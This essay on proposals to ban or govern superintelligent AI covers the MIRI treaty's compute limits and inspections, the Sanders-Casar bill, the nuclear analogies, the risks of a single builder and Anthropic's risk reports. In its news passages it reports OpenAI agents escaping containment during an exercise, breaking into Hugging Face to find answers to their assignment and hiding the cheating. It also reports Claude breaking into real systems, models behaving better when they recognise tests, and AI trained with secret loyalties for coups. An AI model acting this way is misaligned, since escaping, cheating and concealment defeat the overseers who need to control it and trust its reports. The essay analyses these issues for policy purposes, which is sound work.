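Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants to forbid only some AI. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) separates what governments must prohibit, chiefly runaway progress to superintelligence, from what they can manage with ordinary institutions. His ban would cover systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. According to his book's website, Keep The Future Human, developers could still build narrow systems, passive "oracles" that only answer questions, and general systems no better than people.

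He looks to AI chips for enforcement. Phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software, and AI chips could have similar features. Unlike uranium, a chip could be designed to report its location, connect only to chips on a list, or stop after a set amount of calculation until a regulator renewed its licence.

ControlAI campaigns among legislators and the public for a prohibition. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

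The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has gone furthest in drafting a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the advance of general AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would bind the United States as strictly as any other country, and Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American lead.

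The American version is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced through the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* on 3 September 2026. It has not become law. According to their official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would do the following:

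- forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules and a process for reviewing models
- have that agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seek a worldwide ban through agreements, alliances and export controls

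The bill also covers systems with "precursor" traits, or warning signs short of superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit programs able to undermine governments or subvert shutdown commands. Sanders and Casar's summary instead lists evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks as dangerous capabilities whose removal the agency would supervise. Under the summary's account, a company whose model had such a trait would have to repair it, while under Common Dreams's account the company would already have committed a crime by training it.

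### How inspectors would check

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues gives the fullest account of how to verify a ban. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so the draft limits computing operations and chips instead.

| What inspectors count | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
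| | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors approve the run beforehand and watch it |
| | Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from agreed exceptions such as medical AI |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ | Forbidden |
| Linked chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored buildings |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely need to register anything. The chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴ if they ran at half their peak speed in a low-precision format. Someone with a small, undeclared cluster could therefore do little before the treaty's inspectors had time to notice.

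Checking would work in stages:

1. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country finds its large clusters, moves them into declared buildings where necessary, and gives an international technical body a list of the chips. It updates the list every 90 days.
2. Inspectors watch the factories that make AI chips and follow each new chip to a declared building. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving chips and cannot destroy them unobserved.
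3. Before a medium-sized run, the developer shows inspectors its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, have to approve it in writing. They check that it uses only methods on an approved list.
4. Intelligence agencies look for hidden sites with satellites, power records and whistleblowers. Countries can also demand inspections of suspicious places.

Under the draft, an unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. This is the Acheson-Lilienthal principle in a new form. The country must stop the run and report it. If it refuses, the others can go through a dispute process, impose sanctions and finally take steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The draft has little detail about those steps, but one reason it gives for concentrating the chips is that declared data centres are easier to disable.

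Scher and colleagues reverse Baruch's position on voting. The United States and China would form the first executive council, act only by consensus, and each have a veto over the technical body. Scher and colleagues thus accept the argument of Baruch's critics that a vote cannot bind a great power against its will. Every other country would have to follow rules written by these two governments.

### Where nuclear inspection helps

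Arms inspectors have done much of this before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, they could watch the gates of certain factories and weigh, or in some cases X-ray, the vehicles leaving them. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty, but it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States.

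Such methods suit large data centres. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could find sites with 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The locks Aguirre wants on chips would help, but chips secure enough to resist a government may take two to five years to develop, and until then the treaty depends on people inside the data centres.

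Those inspectors would face the problem that worried Oppenheimer's group. Unlike a uranium sample, training code can contain a new idea that an inspector fails to recognise. The list of approved methods is meant to address this, since inspectors would only have to notice that a method was not on it.

### Where software defeats it

New ideas also weaken every limit in the treaty. If they cut compute needs by a factor of *r* each year, a secret project with a fraction *f* of the compute behind today's best models would match them after

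*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln *r* years

At the pace Ho found in 2024, which Carlsmith uses, a project with 10 per cent of the leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with 1 per cent in about four and a half. At Ho's newer estimate of tenfold a year, they would take one year and two years. In two years, that rate would also make 10²² operations, which need no permission, as powerful as 10²⁴ are now.

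Progress would probably slow during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but AI that does research could speed it up again. Scher and colleagues do not want to rely on the slowdown, so the treaty would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable. They concede that such bans are normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would have governments interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence on the rest.

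The research ban is the least convincing part of the design. A researcher can test small ideas on permitted chips and carry the results home in a notebook. Carlsmith thinks that surveillance strong enough to rule out such work worldwide would be frightening in itself. He cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no effective inspections and did not stop the Soviet Union from running a vast secret weapons programme. Scher and colleagues may be right to reply that an unrestrained race is more likely to produce tyranny, because a handful of people could end up in command of a superintelligence, but this does not make the ban enforceable.

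Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could control compute well enough to be reasonably confident, for a few years, that nobody was building a catastrophically dangerous system. He doubts that it could do so for decades.

Models that have already been trained pose a separate problem. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and published many of the weights. The treaty lets people keep running these models and forbids only large changes to them. Scher and colleagues warned that this would no longer be enough once simply running a model could cause a catastrophe, because inspectors would then have to police its use as well. The Chinese open-weight model that broke into Firefox is not that dangerous, but it suggests that such models are getting closer.

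### Agreement without a Hiroshima

In 1946 people already knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Zaidi and Dafoe list that visible horror, and the exhaustion after a world war, among the reasons officials took such a radical plan seriously. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and sceptics of a ban doubt that governments will accept inspectors in their data centres to prevent something many experts consider unlikely.

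Advocates can point to warnings. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the company to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that it went against what their supervisors had asked. The incident helped produce a bill, but Axios could not tell how much support it would get.

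States have occasionally banned a weapon before using it widely, as they did in a 1995 protocol that forbids lasers designed to blind soldiers. But armies had little need for such lasers, whereas companies and governments expect enormous benefits from more capable AI.

The history also weakens the objection. Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement in 1946, so a disaster may not be enough to produce a treaty. Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes", or preparing the methods and institutions for a slowdown now so that governments can use them if the evidence gets worse. Scher and colleagues similarly propose starting with exchanges of information and working up to the full treaty. Preparation costs little and does not yet require agreement on how dangerous AI is.

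### Cheats and the lead

If some countries obey a ban on superintelligence, another could cheat and build it first. Carlsmith responds with an example. Suppose a country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If the rival is racing, the country should race too. But if the risk would fall to 10 per cent with both going slowly, the country would raise it from 10 to 50 per cent by racing alone.

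If extinction is worth 0, a world led by one's own side 1, and a world of shared power *m*, then holding back together is worth 0.9*m* and racing alone is worth 0.5. Restraint is therefore better as long as *m* is above about 0.56. A country that values shared power slightly more than half as much as leading has no reason to cheat, even if it could do so undetected. Carlsmith calls this a stag hunt, which is another name for Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

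Some developers talk as if they were in such a game. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and that Amodei said something similar in February.

The example fails when one player does not believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that puts the risk of extinction near zero will race whatever the others do. Inspection can expose such a government, but only force or sanctions can stop it. A treaty therefore needs both American and Chinese leaders to be seriously afraid of superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither country's leaders were.

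Without a treaty, countries that slowed down would fall behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Even a well-kept treaty might help an authoritarian government narrow the gap, through stolen methods or secrets shared during safety reviews. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit this, and he does not dismiss permanent authoritarian rule as a lesser worry.

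### Do today's models already qualify?

The Act defines superintelligence to include systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. The definition also covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

Reason magazine argued in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would cover existing systems. That is hard to deny under the second definition, which does not specify which humans or how many tasks. Current models prove famous theorems and usually match skilled people on METR's programming tasks, and a prosecutor could call that a broad range. The precursor traits are at least as risky for developers, because several companies' models broke into outside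 systems during tests in 2026.

Supporters of the bill could reply that this is deliberate, since a law that waits until AI is undoubtedly superintelligent will come too late. But a permanent ban is a strange way to deal with a product that hundreds of millions of people already use, and the bill's temporary pause would cover the next generation of models anyway. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by defining superintelligence as AI that could plan and execute the destruction of humanity, and by basing the day-to-day rules on numbers of chips and operations. The Act would be easier to defend if it did the same. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would need an equally careful definition, because AI already writes most of the leading companies' code.

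### What a delay has to buy

Waiting would also do harm if safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith uses rough figures to weigh this harm against the danger from AI. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1 per cent. Even if superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the danger from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get.

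He expects the first few years of safety research to achieve that easily, but thinks later years may not. This favours a pause that governments review regularly over either a permanent ban like the one in the Act or a treaty that lasts until experts agree on a solution. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody knows how long the research will take, and that leaders can end a long halt early more easily than they can extend a short one.

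The Act also raises the question of who has to go first, which divided Baruch and Gromyko. American developers would stop at once, and their government would then try to persuade China to follow. Congress could avoid going first by making the strictest limits depend on matching, inspected limits in China, but the most dangerous work would continue until those were in place.

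## Principles for deciding who may build

Every control described so far, from chip licences to a treaty, lets some people build advanced AI and stops others. Governments have seldom stated a principle for choosing between them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the bomb simply because they already had it. A company or country that has to stop building AI can fairly ask for a better reason, one that its rivals would accept if it applied to them.

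### Five rules and four hard cases

At least five rules could supply such a reason:

- Whoever is ahead: the developer with the most capable models may continue, and everyone behind it must stop.
- Whoever can show it is safe: a developer may train or use a model only after convincing independent outsiders that the chance of catastrophe is below an agreed limit.
- Whoever can guard the result: a developer may build a model only if it can keep the weights from the strongest attacker likely to want them.
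- Whoever answers to the public: a developer may build only if the people it endangers can find out what it is doing and can lawfully stop it.
- Nobody: no one may build AI above a set level of ability, however careful they are.

A ban would stop every builder in the table below, so the table covers only the other four rules.

| Builder | Ahead | Shown safe | Can guard it | Answers to the public |
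|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company in an autocracy | If it leads | Yes, if outsiders can check | Not from its own government | No |
| Careless company in a democracy | If it leads | No | Probably not | Only if the law gives someone power to stop it |
| Elected government that wants AI for surveillance | If it leads | Perhaps, if "safe" means only "under control" | Probably | Yes at first |
| University that publishes everything | It rarely leads | Only for weak models | No | Partly |

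A developer's lead has nothing to do with its care or motives. People who favour letting the leader build reply that stopping it only puts the second-place developer in front. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among critics' complaints Anthropic's comment after the September accord that "you can't do safety from second place". This argument is good when the runner-up is close behind and less careful. But every developer is inclined to think this of its rivals, and it may be wrong about how close they are, as the Allies were about Germany's progress towards a bomb.

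A careful company in an autocracy may run better tests than any American competitor, but it cannot refuse its government. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. American companies face a milder version of this problem, as Anthropic's disputes with the Commerce Department and the Pentagon showed, but they can at least take the government to court.

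Operating in a democracy is not enough to make a careless company answerable to the public. Voters can stop only what they know about, and they are only some of the people at risk. Someone in Lagos can't vote out an American president, and countries without nuclear weapons could make a similar complaint about the countries that have them.

The elected government is harder to judge, because its voters may want the surveillance. But a government that can read every message and identify every protester can make itself very difficult to remove. The accountability rule therefore has to require that the public can still stop the builder once the AI exists, since a fair election beforehand doesn't ensure this.

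The university has no shareholders, and its openness lets other researchers find its mistakes. But it can't guard a model that it gives away, so to pass the safety rule it would have to show that the model stays safe after strangers have removed its safeguards. A sensible regulator would leave the university alone as long as its models were too weak to do serious harm, and would need to decide how much harm counts as serious.

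A ban is the easiest rule to defend as fair because it doesn't require judging anyone's character. But it gives up the benefits of stronger AI, and Carlsmith worries about the power it gives to whoever enforces it. Some proposals that sound like bans still allow one builder. Under ControlAI's plan, for example, a single international laboratory could train the largest models.

### Nine builders or one

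Suppose that a developer has trained a dangerous system without knowing it, and that its tests have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing the system for release. If nine developers reach this point separately, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁹ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent. With a single developer it is 5 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, the result depends on the member who is most optimistic about the risk, even if all of them mean well.

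The 37 per cent figure assumes that the nine developers make their mistakes independently. But they use similar methods, hire from the same pool and often share outside testers, so if one misses a flaw, the others may miss it too. If there is a 3 per cent chance of a blind spot shared by all nine, and each developer's independent errors bring its total chance of error back to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one errs falls to about 20 per cent. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, it would be 5 per cent, the same as for a single developer.

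Competition can also raise the figure. If the race makes developers hurry and doubles each one's error rate to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one mistake rises to 61 per cent, if errors are independent. A monopoly that faces nine dangerous systems over the years, with an independent 5 per cent chance of error each time, also has a 37 per cent chance of making at least one mistake.

Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should do what the group would decide, for example by majority vote. The table shows how much that could help.

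| Who decides on release | Chance of error if mistakes are independent | Chance with a 3% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 5% | 5% |
| Nine developers, each acting alone | 37% | 20% |
| Nine developers, five of whom must approve | 0.003% | 3% |

Having many judges is an advantage, and the danger comes from letting each of them act alone. But if the judges share a blind spot, the advantage shrinks from more than a thousandfold to less than twofold. A panel of developers trained in the same methods would therefore add little, while reviewers who use different methods would add more.

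These figures cover only accidents. A sole builder also has no rival that could expose its abuses, offer the public an alternative or resist it by force. Suppose an accident and a permanent tyranny would be equally bad. One builder is then safer than nine only if the monopoly raises the chance of tyranny by less than about 32 percentage points. With the shared blind spot, that threshold is about 15 points. Nobody can estimate the chance of tyranny well enough to say which is safer, but a small number of builders looks better than either extreme. Three developers with independent errors would have a 14 per cent chance of an accident, and each would have two rivals watching it. They would still have to avoid forming a cartel or taking orders from the same president.

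The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It did not use that monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, although some people urged it to strike. But it did drop two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and no country has used one in war since a second country acquired them. One case from the end of a world war can't prove that monopolies are dangerous, but it should worry anyone who supports a single AI project on the grounds that its owners would be trustworthy.

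### One person's decision

Even with several builders, a single person may control each one. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Releasing a model causes harm indirectly and later, if users turn it to attacking power grids, for example, or making biological weapons. But she argues that both arrangements let one person make a decision that could affect millions.

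She notes that most Americans dislike the president's sole authority, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that in China, by contrast, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

Sole control of AI looks harder to justify than sole control of nuclear weapons. Defenders of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons say that a missile from Russia could arrive in about half an hour, which leaves no time for a committee. An AI company prepares a release for weeks or months. It would lose some sales and perhaps part of its lead by waiting for a second signature, but a day's delay would not kill anyone.

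Some people inside the companies share this worry. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) recounts how a New Yorker profile of Sam Altman opens with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, doubting that Altman should have his "finger on the button". The profile's reporters also examined Altman's dealings with Gulf states, which they discussed on a Lawfare podcast (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The head of a company can make agreements with foreign governments without voters at home ever seeing them.

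Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a formal check on the company's leaders, can appoint four of its seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could therefore ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. The trust makes it harder for one person to decide alone, though the public does not choose its members.

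Gibbons also objects to the Manhattan Project framing. She lists it among three under-examined parts of the nuclear comparison and argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In her view, the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme would give it less of both, because such a programme is meant to finish early.

### Restraining a single project

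Aschenbrenner's government-led project would take the decision away from company executives. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, argues that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies but might make China race harder. A single project could have better security, but it would be a more attractive target for spies. The paper tentatively opposes centralising, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

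Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explained in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how someone might abuse control of advanced AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and a coup can fail because soldiers and officials refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs and obeyed only the head of the project would remove this obstacle. A leader or an insider could also train them to have a secret loyalty that persists after the government deploys them widely. Even without either kind of loyalty, a small group with sole access to the best AI could plan better than everyone trying to stop it.

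The proposed remedies include training models to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders search for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. Sharing access conflicts with the rule about guarding the result, because each additional body could leak the model. Letting these bodies use the model on a secure server, without giving them the weights, reduces that conflict.

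Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for a centralised American project without recommending that the government start one. Such a project might not require nationalising any companies. Read literally, the Defense Production Act would let the president direct so many chips to the project that other companies could no longer train frontier models, although lawyers dispute how far that power goes.

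Her main safeguard is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to reject important decisions, such as training a new model or letting an existing one do more on its own. Staff would report a model's abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever the model showed a listed dangerous ability. Either staff or leadership could call an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, so that the people responsible for reducing the risk would not be assessing their own work.

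Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint rather than just record it. Another division would prepare for several emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

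Most of these safeguards protect better against accidents than against a determined president. A board can block a training run only if the president cannot replace or ignore its members, and courts work slowly compared with AI progress. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to plan from the start how it would use a decisive lead without using violence or taking away rivals' sovereignty. She admits this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy. By then its large staff and budget might make it hard to redirect, as the Manhattan Project kept going after its original reason had disappeared.

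### Has any builder shown that it is safe?

Anthropic offers the best test of the safety rule because it has published a long argument that its models are safe and let outsiders criticise that argument. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from models automating research as "very low". METR (2026) agreed, mostly because its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the rating. Part of that evidence came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

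ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that in the second report, covering February to July, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case about misalignment on eight main claims. It argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That would weaken several of the claims at once, since models may behave better when they recognise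 a test.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, although the criticism was severe.

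If a model passes the safety rule only because it is weak, its successor may not pass, and successors are arriving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models had posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

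For the assessment of acceleration, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before publication. The company said it did not want to help other developers move faster. This is reasonable, but it exposes a conflict between two of the rules, because a developer has to reveal evidence to show that it is safe and hide some of the same evidence to guard what it has built. Trusted evaluators can examine the hidden evidence, but the public then has to rely on their judgment.

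A more basic difficulty, raised by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on tests of its model's behaviour, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether training made the model trustworthy or only taught it to pass the tests. She worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before anyone knows what a sound claim would look like. If she is right, no developer can yet meet the strict form of the safety rule, because nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe and compare it with a limit.

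Outside scrutiny is still useful. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth, which dated from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also allowed some outside checking. They joined Anthropic in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies.

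### The November statement and Anthropic's defence

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a public attack on the company's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and declares that it "is not a safe AI company". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) accuses the company of trying to consolidate power. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists more specific charges, including that Anthropic dropped its promises to pause unilaterally and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

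*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They include Nate Soares, who wants to stop superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views can't all be applying the same standard of safety. They share a distrust of a company that treats its own dominance as good for everyone, which is mostly a complaint about accountability. The statement adds no technical evidence to METR's reviews, and it singles out Anthropic while acknowledging that rivals are in the same race.

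Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had answered similar criticism in October in a reply to the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to raise standards across the industry by building powerful AI responsibly, a strategy he calls a "race to the top". He thinks this works much better if the company has one of the best models. He listed decisions that cost Anthropic money, such as strict filters against biological misuse and support for California's AI law when regulation was unpopular. In his summary, Mowshowitz adds the delay of its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

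Amodei conceded some mistakes, including a letter telling Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later retracted the letter. He defended the weaker promises on pausing as necessary for flexibility. On the day the shares began trading, he pledged that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control.

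Amodei's argument has a weakness. If Anthropic can improve the industry only from the front, then by pausing for long it would lose the influence that justifies building at all. It would have to abandon its strategy just when its pledge matters most. Amodei could reply that a leader can pause briefly without losing its influence and can press for rules that slow everyone, as he has done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also credits the company with disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept quiet. That candour is a good reason to prefer Anthropic to a more secretive developer, but it does not show that the next model will be safe.

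### The scientists who wanted a say

The bomb's builders disagreed over who should decide how it was used, and some of them wanted to influence the government's decision. James Franck, a German physicist and Nobel laureate, had joined the Chicago laboratory on the condition that he could present his views on the bomb's use to a senior official if the United States was about to have one before anyone else.

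In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and Seaborg. Their report, dated 11 June, made this argument:

1. Other countries could overcome America's head start in perhaps three or four years, and secrecy would not stop them.
2. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race.
3. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that such an agreement needed.
4. The United States should therefore first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of many countries. If Japan still refused to surrender, it might use the bomb with international and public approval.

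Franck took the report to Washington, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was not available and may never have read it. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work, attached a note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives an early end to the war might save. On 16 June a panel of four scientists, Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, told the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They doubted that any demonstration would end the war. The bomb might also have failed during a demonstration, and the Army would have only a few at first. The four added that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions.

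Szilard then petitioned the president in July, but Groves kept the petition from reaching Truman in time. Szilard had softened his first draft to win more support. A poll of 150 Chicago scientists that month suggests the signers were not an isolated group. Only 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a "military demonstration" in Japan before full use, but that phrase was vague enough for Compton to treat the result as support for the government's plans. When Szilard later tried to publish the petition, the Army classified it.

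The Franck committee was right about the timing, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. Its central claim is harder to judge, because Stalin had his own reasons to refuse international control and a demonstration might not have saved the 1946 negotiations. After the war, when secrecy no longer prevented them from campaigning, the scientists had some success. They lobbied against a bill that would have set harsh penalties for security breaches and allowed military officers to run atomic energy. Congress chose a civilian commission instead.

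*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) argues from this history that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral duty to use it. An earlier Common Dreams essay stresses how wartime secrecy suppressed their dissent. Both points are fair, but the scientists had most of their influence while the project still needed them, and most of them organised only when the bomb was nearly ready.

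AI researchers can publish their objections, join a rival or refuse to train the next model, and their employers still need them. But the researchers also have a financial reason to stay quiet, which Szilard's colleagues did not have. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, which could lose value if the company delayed a model. Franck had a promise that someone senior would hear him. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, a researcher with a similar objection could raise it anonymously and would be entitled to a decision as well as a hearing.
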